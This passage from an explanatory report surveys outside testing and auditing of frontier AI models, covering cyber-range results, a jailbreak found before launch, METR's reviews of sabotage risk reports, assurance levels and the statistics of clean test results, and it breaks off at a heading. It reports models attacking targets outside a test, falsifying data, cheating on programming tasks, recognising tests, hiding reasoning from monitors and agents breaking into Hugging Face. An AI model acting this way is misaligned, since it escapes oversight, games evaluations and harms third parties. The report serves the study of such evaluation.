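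The Forum insists that outside assessment complements internal work rather than replacing it, and it leaves the timing and depth to the developer, as one would expect from an industry body. But it also acknowledges that few organisations can carry out outside assessments rigorously and securely, and that their results are hard to compare without technical standards.

### The December 2026 cyber-range result

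A cyber range is a simulated computer network that a model can attack without hurting anyone. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a range called The Last Ones, which requires a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

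AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a larger and better protected company. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the design went through a security review and that nobody planted a way in. This makes the test more realistic, because a model has to find weaknesses that the designers did not intend.

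AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models broke into the network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

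Three conditions made success easier. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not show what an ordinary customer could do. No security team was watching the network, whereas a real company might notice an intruder within five hours. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI had planned. This mistake casts more doubt on the exact figures than on the overall finding, because the jump from no successes to 23 successes in 23 completed runs is very large.

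In AISI's view, the result supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. Within the limits of a simulation, Zero Energy comes close to directly testing the part of OpenAI's definition that covers new kinds of attack. In the Forum's terms, it is a robustness assessment, in which AISI used its own method and reached the same conclusion as OpenAI.

The outside evidence was more mixed when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. Irregular had seen the model find serious, previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and databases, but had seen no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own specialists had stronger evidence. They had watched Astra, without expert advice, break through the protections of a widely used browser and of an operating system. Despite its conflict of interest, the company rated its model more dangerous than the published outside tests alone would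 have justified.

Customers were already using both models by the time AISI published, so the practical message was for the people who defend networks. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports the NCSC's advice that organisations must reassess their resilience now. AISI had confirmed how capable the models were but had not ruled on whether OpenAI should have released them.

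### A fix before release

Outside testing can lead a developer to fix a model before release. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the spring of 2026, AISI tested its safeguards and found a universal jailbreak, a way around them that works for many different forbidden requests, in six hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the company then fixed the problem, and other outside red-teamers it had engaged confirmed that the launch version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had verified.

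AISI could not confirm this because it was unable to test the final configuration properly. Its testing was still valuable, since it found a real weakness that OpenAI then worked on, but the evidence that the repair succeeded comes from OpenAI. Transformer fairly concludes that nobody outside the company knew whether GPT-5.5 was safe to release, while granting that it might well have been. Unlike a building inspector who finds a fault, AISI had no right to come back and check the repair.

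### When two developers tested each other

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through the API available to any paying developer. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards around their models to keep them from interrupting the tests. OpenAI mostly let the Claude models reason before answering, and repeated some tests with reasoning switched off.

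Most outside testing suffers from a shortage of skilled people. The exchange solved this problem, because few organisations know as much about testing frontier models as another frontier developer. But OpenAI warned against exact comparisons between the two companies' models, since each company had better access to its own models and knew them far better.

A rival also has reasons to judge unfairly. It gains if its competitor looks bad, and in a mutual exchange it may be lenient in the hope of the same treatment, so neither company was a true third party. Publishing both sets of results gave readers some protection, since either company could have challenged an unfair finding. Such an exchange can uncover problems but could not support a certificate.

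### Access and time on 2026 models

The terms that developers offer differ between evaluators, and even between successive models from the same company.

| Model | Evaluator | What it received | Time | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | AISI | A version with safeguards | Six hours to break them | Could not verify the final safeguards |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Apollo | No view of the model's reasoning | Not given | Could not compare its reasoning with Astra's |
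| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo | Near-final version, reasoning visible for two days | Three days | Low rates of misbehaviour proved little |
| GPT-6 Astra | AISI | Raw reasoning, but many summaries missing | "Limited" | Could not finish the tests of Astra as an agent |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | AISI | Nothing before release | None | No pre-release test |

Even a small difference in access can limit which models an evaluator can compare. Apollo found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned that Astra might be in a test in 41.1 per cent of samples at one setting and 50.6 per cent at the highest. GPT-5.6 Sol was the natural comparison, but Apollo had not been able to read that model's reasoning. It used the older GPT-5.5 instead, whose reasoning mentioned a possible test in 27.7 per cent of samples at the first setting.

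Apollo's best result for Astra came from a simulated research task, in which the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo declined to treat low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the model so often suspected it was being tested and because three days was a short time for testing.

AISI planned to monitor Astra during hacking tests by reading summaries of the model's reasoning, but on long tasks up to 80 per cent of the summaries were missing. OpenAI published this complaint, along with AISI's warning that missing summaries could also hamper monitoring after release.

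### Findings without a vote

None of these evaluators approves a release. Astra launched despite some uncomfortable outside findings. AISI put the model into simulated hacking exercises where it appeared to have internet access by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled out using the internet more explicitly, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500. AISI also found that Astra could solve much harder mathematics problems than GPT-5.6 Sol without writing down its reasoning, which makes it harder to supervise. Astra had an even chance of solving problems that correspond to about 31 minutes of work, compared with under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

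AISI concluded that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. It had not tested whether Astra does so, and it made no claim about how well people can monitor the model overall. OpenAI made that judgement, acknowledging that its own tests also showed a substantial decline but explaining that other results had left it confident enough to release the model. Its leadership, rather than the evaluators, decided that the safeguards were sufficient.

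Critics argue that evaluators are weak because they depend on the developer's goodwill. Transformer argues that a company need not listen to evaluators, and that nothing would stop Anthropic or any other developer from doing what OpenAI did with GPT-5.5. The evidence for these two claims is uneven.

The record supports the claim that relying on developers' goodwill limits what outside evaluators can find. AISI did not get early access to Claude Mythos 5.1, Apollo had only three days with Astra, and the repair of GPT-5.5 went unverified. Each may have an innocent explanation, such as a crowded schedule, but in each case the evaluator could not compel the developer to act differently.

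The published evidence mostly goes against the other claim, that evaluators soften their findings so that developers keep working with them. Apollo played down its own favourable result in OpenAI's system card. On 28 September, 25 days after Astra's release, AISI announced that in its simulations Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The summary of AISI's findings in OpenAI's card leaves out this comparison, and the card opens with the claim that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both statements can be true, since OpenAI relied on different tests, but a reader of the card alone would have missed an important qualification. AISI could add it because it publishes its own findings.

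This evidence is biased because outsiders cannot count the reports that an evaluator toned down or never wrote, or the tests that a developer quietly declined. AISI is also publicly funded, so it can risk annoying a developer more easily than a small firm that needs the next contract can.

Outside evaluators can test some models without the developer's permission. They can buy access to released models, and they can download models whose weights are public, as AISI did when it compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed models. But they need permission to test a closed model before release, when the results can still change the launch, or to test one with its safeguards off.

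## How an audit of a developer is carried out

An auditor begins with what the developer has said and done. Suppose a system card states that the company tested whether the final version of its closed model would help with biological weapons, and that the head of safety read the results before the launch. An evaluator with permission to test the model can learn what it does, and may get similar scores, but can't learn from them which version the company tested or when anyone read the results. To find out, an auditor needs test logs, dated documents and meeting records, and compares them with the company's safety framework. Companies rarely publish such records, so the auditor needs access to the files as well as to the model.

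Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine together a company's models and the software around them, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions. They include hardware because records of chip activity can reveal a training run that nobody mentioned. Studying how the company makes decisions lets auditors judge how far to trust a document, based on who wrote it and what incentives that person faced.

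### From the contract to the published report

Brundage and colleagues adapt a sequence of audit stages from ordinary auditing, and reviews of AI developers have so far followed parts of it. An audit starts with a contract that sets out the auditor's objectives and duties, the records the auditor may see, and what the auditor may publish. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has written a standard, AEF-1, under which evaluators disclose who they are, what they examined, and how the developer limited access and publication.

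The contract also binds the auditor to secrecy. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers working directly on an unreleased model know about it, and they refer to it by a codename.

The next step is to set the scope of the audit, which may cover misuse, harmful behaviour that nobody intended, the theft of models or data, or social harms such as addiction to chatbots. The auditor also has to choose among the developer's many models, including those that only its employees use. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to widen the scope if they find something unexpected, because a narrow scope lets a company technically keep its commitments while the serious risks go unexamined.

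The auditor then needs criteria, which may come from laws, international standards, industry good practice or the company's own promises. If a company's framework says that an advisory group reviews the results before each launch, the auditor can easily check for the review and its date. A promise of "adequate" safeguards is much harder to check because the auditor must first decide what "adequate" means. Brundage and colleagues concede that no generally accepted set of criteria for frontier AI is detailed enough yet.

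*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies in the White House accord have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, but that their dates for control standards fall in the following January. Some auditors may therefore sign a contract before they know which standards they will audit against.

Some kinds of audit evidence are stronger than others. The weakest is a representation, a formal statement by the company's staff that something is true. Internal documents are better, especially those that predate plans for an audit. Logs and computing records are better still, because they are harder to alter afterwards. Interviews show how people make decisions in practice, which may differ from the written policy. An auditor can also rerun a sample of the company's tests to see whether the staff ran them as described,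 and can check that the model under audit is the one customers are using.

Both sides have secrets to protect during this stage. A developer may let auditors read sensitive files only on its premises or on monitored computers. The auditor doesn't want the developer to see the test questions, since the company could train its next model on them. Anthropic and AISI have tried out software that protects both parties, though only on small systems not in commercial use. Google took part in a similar pilot in August 2026. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind staff as writing that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

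A company may also refuse to hand over a record. If it does so without good justification, Brundage and colleagues would have the auditor draw an adverse inference. Financial auditors already do this by qualifying their opinion or declining to give one.

Once the auditor has drafted its findings, the company can correct factual errors, supply missing context and respond to the preliminary conclusions. This stage is necessary because outsiders sometimes misunderstand things, but it also lets the company bargain over the wording. The proposed safeguard is a written record of each objection and how the auditor dealt with it. If the two sides still disagree, they go to arbitration.

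The auditor then writes a report that gives an opinion, which is an overall conclusion with any reservations, and recommends fixes. The report also states the audit's scope, what the auditor left out and why, the level of assurance, and the auditor's reasoning. It should name the model version and safeguards the opinion covers.

Under the proposal, the board, the responsible executives and, in some cases, regulators receive the full report. Other employees and government bodies could get a lightly redacted version. The public gets a summary, and the auditor attests that it is fair so that readers don't have to trust the company alone to summarise criticism of itself.

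### How sure the auditor is

Accountants offer two levels of assurance, limited and reasonable. For limited assurance, they mostly ask questions and look for figures that don't fit together. They then report only that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the company's statement is wrong. For reasonable assurance, they collect enough evidence to conclude that the statement is correct in all important respects. This is still not a guarantee, because they work from samples and may miss a clever fraud.

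The difference is easy to miss in a press release. In Brundage and colleagues' example of a limited conclusion about AI, auditors with three weeks and API access found no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. A hurried reader may take this to mean that the system cannot help with them. In their example from the next level up, the auditors reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it had followed its release procedure.

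They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make such differences visible. Each level includes the access of the levels below it.

| Level | Duration | Access | Main methods | What it can rule out | Feasible? (judged in January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an API, with safeguards on or off; its reasoning; a few internal documents | Private tests for dangerous abilities, brief red-teaming, interviews about governance | Dangers that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps between policies and documents, basic failures of safeguards | Yes, in early pilots |
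| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals, samples of logs and training data, computing records, safety cases, staff in several departments | Repeating a sample of internal tests, looking for deliberate underperformance, comparing practice with policy | Negligence, cherry-picked results and breaches of policy, in the areas sampled | By mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data, detailed logs, internal messages about safety | Constant automated monitoring, review of major decisions as they happen | Most concealment, and large training runs that the company did not disclose | Not yet; perhaps early 2027 |
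| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, and facilities at short notice | Several independent teams, surprise inspections, checks of the hardware itself | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Not yet; perhaps late 2027 |

The biggest change between levels comes at AAL-3. Up to AAL-2, an auditor can find mistakes and carelessness but assumes that the company is not lying. From AAL-3 on, the auditor also looks for lies. AAL-4 is based partly on how arms control treaties are verified, and Brundage and colleagues think it may one day be used to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

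The paper calls AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommends it as the minimum for all frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It also acknowledges that some other fields would not count work at AAL-1 as an audit. It roughly estimates that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year. These sums are small for a frontier developer, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Building the monitoring tools and persuading companies to open their systems are harder problems.

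An assurance level measures the auditor's confidence, not the developer's safety, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

The levels are preliminary, and the people who proposed them want auditing to become more common. Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, launched an institute called AVERI in January 2026 to promote auditing. He writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute plans some pilot audits but does not aim to become the industry's auditor.

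### What METR found in Anthropic's sabotage report

The best-documented review of a developer's safety claims began in the summer of 2025. Anthropic had drafted an argument that its models were unlikely to sabotage anything important, partly as practice for future obligations under its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of the models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible".

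The report considers nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data or copying itself out of the company's systems. Anthropic based its reassurance largely on three claims about Claude Opus 4: that it was unreliable at long and complex tasks, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and that it probably had no stable dangerous goals.

METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report from 20 August to 28 October. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal team, sample data from its alignment tests, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. METR could also ask Apollo Research about its tests of an early version of the model.

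METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions it wanted to rely on, including that nobody had trained the model in a way that would hide a relevant ability, and that the model had never been seen to underperform on purpose. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each assumption and explain why. Because the answers were the company's own claims, METR asked to interview employees who had not read them. By the time of publication it had interviewed one volunteer and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. The check was sensible, but a single interview can't establish much about a whole company.

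The checklist uncovered a problem that a test of the model could easily have missed. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors read this text for signs of bad intentions. If training rewards reasoning that looks innocent, a model may learn to write innocent reasoning whatever it is about to do. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of its report and later published information about the problem. Nothing suggests that the first answer was dishonest, but Anthropic had not checked it carefully enough.

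METR agreed with the main conclusion that the risk was low. Its main disagreement was about hidden reasoning. METR thought that Opus 4 might pursue a bad goal, or recognise a test, almost by instinct and without writing anything down. That would make Anthropic's alignment tests less reassuring than the company believed. METR still considered such hidden reasoning unlikely, given the model's limited abilities and experience with earlier models. An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, but the published version lists 3 and 9, mainly because Anthropic had dealt with many of the others.

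METR also compared the full report with the public one, which was useful because readers could not have judged the redactions themselves. It found the redactions small, clearly marked and justified on balance. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a summary of some of the redacted information about how its models differed.

METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, and it could not publish the answers to the checklist. Anthropic read the review before publication under a nondisclosure agreement but made no changes.

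### The review of gpt-oss

Anyone can download OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and train it further, so safeguards that work at launch may not last. To estimate the worst case, OpenAI trained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking before releasing it in August 2025. Repeating this work would have taken a lot of resources, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results.

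METR (2025) was one of these assessors. OpenAI sent it an early draft of the research paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests on o4-mini, an older model that had gone through the same treatment. OpenAI would consider only recommendations that were relevant to catastrophic risk, improved the tests or the elicitation, and could be carried out in 14 business days with obtainable data. METR did not assess the model's abilities as a whole or consider whether OpenAI should release the weights.

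METR made 17 recommendations and marked 6 as highly urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA, so a model's result on this test might decide whether OpenAI rated the model High. OpenAI added training data that resembled the test more closely. It also fixed an earlier version of the test that had overstated performance, and ran all the models again. OpenAI says it adopted 9 of the 17 recommendations, while METR counts 8.

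METR was least satisfied with OpenAI's response to its request to publish clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI replied that it used a "holistic process", and later that it had internal thresholds for biology and chemistry, set in advance. It did not tell METR what these were. METR could therefore judge how hard OpenAI had tried to make the model dangerous, but could not check the result against OpenAI's thresholds. OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the High level.

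OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's text. It required one material change, the removal of a reference to differences between the early draft and the published paper. METR disclosed the edit and the reason for it, and said its conclusions had stayed the same.

### Reviews in 2026

METR reviewed a second sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, in February and March 2026. It asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions, and Anthropic revised the report after seeing a draft of the review. METR then published reviews of both the original report and the revision, and it recommends reading the review of the original (METR 2026). In response to the revision, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. Publishing both reviews is an improvement on the year before, because readers can see what Anthropic fixed.

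METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the risk is "very low but not negligible", but its disagreements are sharper. METR thought that Opus 4.6 could probably recognise many of Anthropic's artificial test scenarios, and it had seen the model misbehave in ways that the alignment tests missed. The model cheated in more than 10 per cent of runs in one set of long programming tasks. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's tests, but METR recorded its view of that claim as "uncertain".

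The other large objection was that Anthropic had little evidence about the limits of the model's abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees and reported that none of them believed the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that five had originally thought this likely or already possible, and had changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR could not tell how much pressure they had felt.

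METR also admitted that it was more confident because customers had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. An auditor who has to give an opinion before a release will not have this evidence. Anthropic had a general veto over the review's publication, which METR wants to limit to redactions in future.

In May, METR (2026) published a review of another part of Anthropic's safety case, the claim that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of a catastrophe through automating research. METR agreed with the claim but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had again used the survey, which METR considered too small and too coarse, and had counted one missing response as a "no". On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of its own later tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating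 a key field. Anthropic planned some changes after seeing the review. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) takes them into account but still finds that the report does not adequately support its conclusion.

This is somewhat reassuring about Opus 4.6, but less reassuring about whether Anthropic would notice when a later model becomes dangerous, because the company would be relying on the same kind of evidence.

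The next outside examination dealt with an accident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, to analyse it. They published 91 pages in August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Three researchers spent six days in total at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They looked mostly at the week from 7 to 13 July. Their scope excluded earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for repairs. METR took no payment for the work.

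Readers of the forum LessWrong disagreed about these terms when they discussed *Brief independent investigation*. One complained that the researchers had to keep to a fixed list of questions and could not experiment with the model responsible for most of the activity. Others replied that OpenAI had planned for two days, then invited the researchers back twice when the data proved insufficient, and that it had locked its own staff out of that model too. Another argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and could refuse access next time. OpenAI did control what the investigators could study, but outsiders still learned more than they would have from the company's account alone, and METR stated publicly what was out of scope.

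The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR now wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data.

### Which level these reviews reached

Both sabotage reviews are at AAL-1 by the table's criteria, with one feature of AAL-2. METR read the unredacted safety argument, which an AAL-1 auditor would not normally see. But it relied heavily on Anthropic's answers, interviewed very few people, and did not systematically repeat the company's tests or check its computing records. The review of the research section was similar in depth but narrower in scope.

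The gpt-oss review falls short of AAL-1 in one respect, because METR examined OpenAI's methods without testing the model itself. The Hugging Face investigation doesn't fit the scale well. It had closer access to raw records than AAL-1 requires, but for only six days, and it sought to answer questions about an event rather than measure the company against a standard.

So none of the five reached AAL-2, although Brundage and colleagues had thought it achievable by mid-2026. An older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, explains that METR had not meant to claim it had audited anything. METR's later reviews are much closer to audits, but they still lack agreed criteria and a right to see the records.

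AAL-2 may become harder to reach because, as Krywko observes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. An AAL-2 audit takes months, and by the time it ends the developer may be selling a different model. The findings about how the company makes decisions would probably stay valid longer than the test results.

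### What existing certificates attest

Companies can already get certificates related to AI. The best known is for ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for AI management systems. An AI management system is the set of policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews by which an organisation controls its work on AI. The certifier checks that the organisation's system meets the standard's requirements. Both a hospital that uses AI to schedule appointments and a company that trains frontier models can qualify.

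The certificate covers how the organisation works. The standard requires the organisation to assess its risks but lets it decide how much risk to accept, and sets no limit on how much a model may help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

AIUC-1, the certificate for AI agents that Desai describes, examines the technology more directly because it includes technical tests. It covers agents that a business offers or uses, such as one that answers customers' questions. A company that sells such an agent has often built it on someone else's model and may never have seen that model without its safeguards. A good result is evidence that the agent works properly in its job, but it does not show how dangerous the underlying model is.

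Determining whether a frontier model is safe would require a stated limit on catastrophic risk, evidence about that model, and someone with a mandate to judge whether the risk is within the limit. Neither certificate provides all three. An auditor could still save time with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, for example by relying on the certifier's finding that the company assigns responsibility for its risk assessments. The auditor would then have to read the assessments and check whether they were right about the model.

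## What tests and audits can establish

A developer, an outside evaluator or an auditor may examine a model and find nothing wrong. That result is more reassuring the more likely the examiner was to find a problem if there was one. Two small calculations show how much this likelihood matters.

### Three hundred trials without a failure

A model that refuses all 300 dangerous requests in a test may still fail sometimes. One that fails once in a thousand requests will usually get through 300 without a mistake.

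If a model fails each trial with probability p, independently of the other trials, the probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians conventionally use a 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate, which is the value of p that makes this probability 5 per cent. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" in 1983, and Kaur (2026) applies it to tests of AI models in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*.

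If a model completes 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If people then use the model 10 million times in similar ways, the test result is compatible with anywhere from zero to about 100,000 failures. To lower the bound to one in a million, testers would need about 3 million trials without a failure, all drawn from real use.

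| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 10 million uses | Chance that a model failing once in 1,000 uses passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 | 74% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 57,000 | 59% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 14,000 | 12% |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 10 | Practically none |

The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, and AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520. A model that does harm once in a thousand uses therefore has a better than even chance of a perfect score on AdvBench.

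Real tests are often weaker than these figures suggest, because the trials are not independent. Test writers tend to produce many versions of the same request, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the next. Kaur calculates that if prompts come in families of 25, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, the test provides only about 29 per cent as much information as the same number of independent prompts. Three hundred such prompts would be worth about 88 independent ones, and the bound would rise from 1 per cent to roughly 3.4 per cent. Similarly, a hundred questions from an expert count as one trial if each question builds on the last answer.

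The bound also applies only to requests like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 real user queries, and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Some difference is to be expected, since both benchmarks try to imitate attackers, who are a small minority of users. But Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks, so it is hard to check how good the imitation is.

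Testers also have to decide what counts as a failure, and their choice may affect which model looks more reliable. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports results under three definitions: harmful answers only, harmful answers plus other failures to refuse, and both of these plus gibberish. Gemma failed to refuse 14 per cent of the time but produced almost no gibberish, while GPT-OSS produced gibberish 6 per cent of the time.

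Testers can prove that a model is able to produce a harmful output by reproducing it, but they can't prove the model is unable to do so, no matter how many trials they run without a failure.

### What a clean audit report is worth

The rule of three does not apply to an audit, because an audit is not a long series of similar trials. How much confidence a clean report justifies depends on how common serious failings are, what share of them the audit detects, and how often it raises a false alarm. Nobody knows these numbers for frontier developers, so the figures below are invented.

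In a hypothetical group of 1,000 developers, 100 have a serious failing, such as safeguards that do not work as described. Auditors who detect 60 per cent of failings would catch 60 of these developers and miss 40. If the auditors also raised false alarms about 5 per cent of the 900 sound developers, the other 855 would get a clean report. In total, 895 developers would get a clean report, including the 40 whose failings were missed. A clean report would therefore lower the probability that a developer has a serious failing from 10 per cent to about 4.5 per cent.

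If the auditors detect only 20 per cent of failings, they miss 80, and about 8.6 per cent of the 935 clean reports are wrong. Without the report, a reader would have put the probability of a failing at 10 per cent, so the audit has provided very little information, although the two reports could have exactly the same wording.

In general, a clean report multiplies the odds of a failing (the probability that there is one divided by the probability that there is not) by (1 − detection rate) / (1 − false alarm rate). For the better audit, this is 0.4 / 0.95, or about 0.42. The result also depends on how common serious failings are. If half of all developers had one, a developer with a clean report from the better audit would still have about a 30 per cent chance of a serious failing.

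False alarms matter more when the report is unfavourable. The better audit produces 105 unfavourable reports, of which 60 are correct, so an unfavourable report raises the probability of a failing from 10 to 57 per cent. One from the weaker audit raises it only to 31 per cent. In both cases the right response is to investigate further.

"Detects" here means "detects and reports". The calculation is the same whether an auditor misses a failing for lack of time or access, or notices it but has reasons to keep quiet.

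Kaur applies the same formula to red-teaming. Suppose an attack campaign would succeed against 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. If it would also succeed against 85 per cent of acceptable models, its failure reduces the odds by only a third. To interpret a failed campaign, readers therefore need to know how often the red team breaks acceptable models as well as dangerous ones.

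Testers can estimate their detection rate by trying their method on a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur observes that developers routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their tests detect them. An audit's reliability is harder to measure. Brundage and colleagues suggest having a second auditor repeat the work with the same access, which would reveal careless mistakes but not problems that both auditors overlook.

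### Weak elicitation

Whether a test detects a capability depends heavily on elicitation. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the effect of one part of elicitation, the computing budget, counted in tokens. About 8 per cent of a set of hacking tasks were solved only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. No model finished The Last Ones, AISI's small simulated company network, with less than 30 million.

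Small token budgets cut off the longest tasks first, and these are often the most worrying. AISI expresses hacking ability as a time horizon. This is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 80 per cent of the time. One recent model had a horizon of about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 4 hours with 50 million. For the best models, the same increase raised the estimate from about 2 hours to 14. A score that is still rising when the test stops is only a lower bound on the model's ability.

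*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind AISI's findings, reports tests of up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, in which newer models usually gained more from a large computing budget. A test with a fixed budget may therefore miss more of what a new model can do than it did for the previous one. In the hacking tests, the models could tell whether each attempt had succeeded, which makes a task easier, but a real intruder usually can too. Extra computing power did not help on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, where every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

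Elicitation depends on method as well as budget. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR in which, on some tasks, the elicitation method made a much larger difference than the model version. Since outsiders with better tools may get more out of a model than its developer did, *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) recommends that developers publish their results as lower bounds and describe how they tested. Developers would then replace "the model cannot do this" with the more accurate "we did not get the model to do this with these tools and this budget".

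Tests can also overstate a model's abilities. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that benchmark tasks often resemble the tasks models are trained on, so a model with a high score may not do as well on messier work. This should worry a customer who wants a competent assistant, but a score that is too low is the greater concern for someone judging whether a model is too dangerous to release.

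### A poor match between test and claim

A thorough test may still support a different claim from the one a company makes. Researchers distinguish construct validity (whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure) from ecological validity (whether its conditions resemble real use).

XSTest illustrates the problem of construct validity. It contains 250 safe prompts that check whether a model refuses harmless requests, so a good result shows that the model is not overcautious. Those prompts do not test whether a model is safe to deploy, though people also cite the benchmark as evidence of that.

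The wording and format of the questions can matter as much as their subject. A model may refuse a request and then comply when the user puts it in the past tense, in another language or in code. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points between formats such as multiple-choice and open-ended questions. A developer that tests only one format can't predict from the result how much the score would differ in another.

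Ability and inclination also need separate tests. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that showing a system can complete a task is weak evidence of when it will attempt the task or how reliably it will succeed. AISI's Zero Energy result from December 2026 established that two models with their safeguards off could break into a well-protected network, but not how often either would try in ordinary use. The value of a test of inclination also depends on whether the situation is realistic. Anthropic says that how much its own alarming test transcripts should change anyone's view of the risk depends on whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use.

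Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the hazardous episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39 per cent of the others.

### Examining the wrong thing

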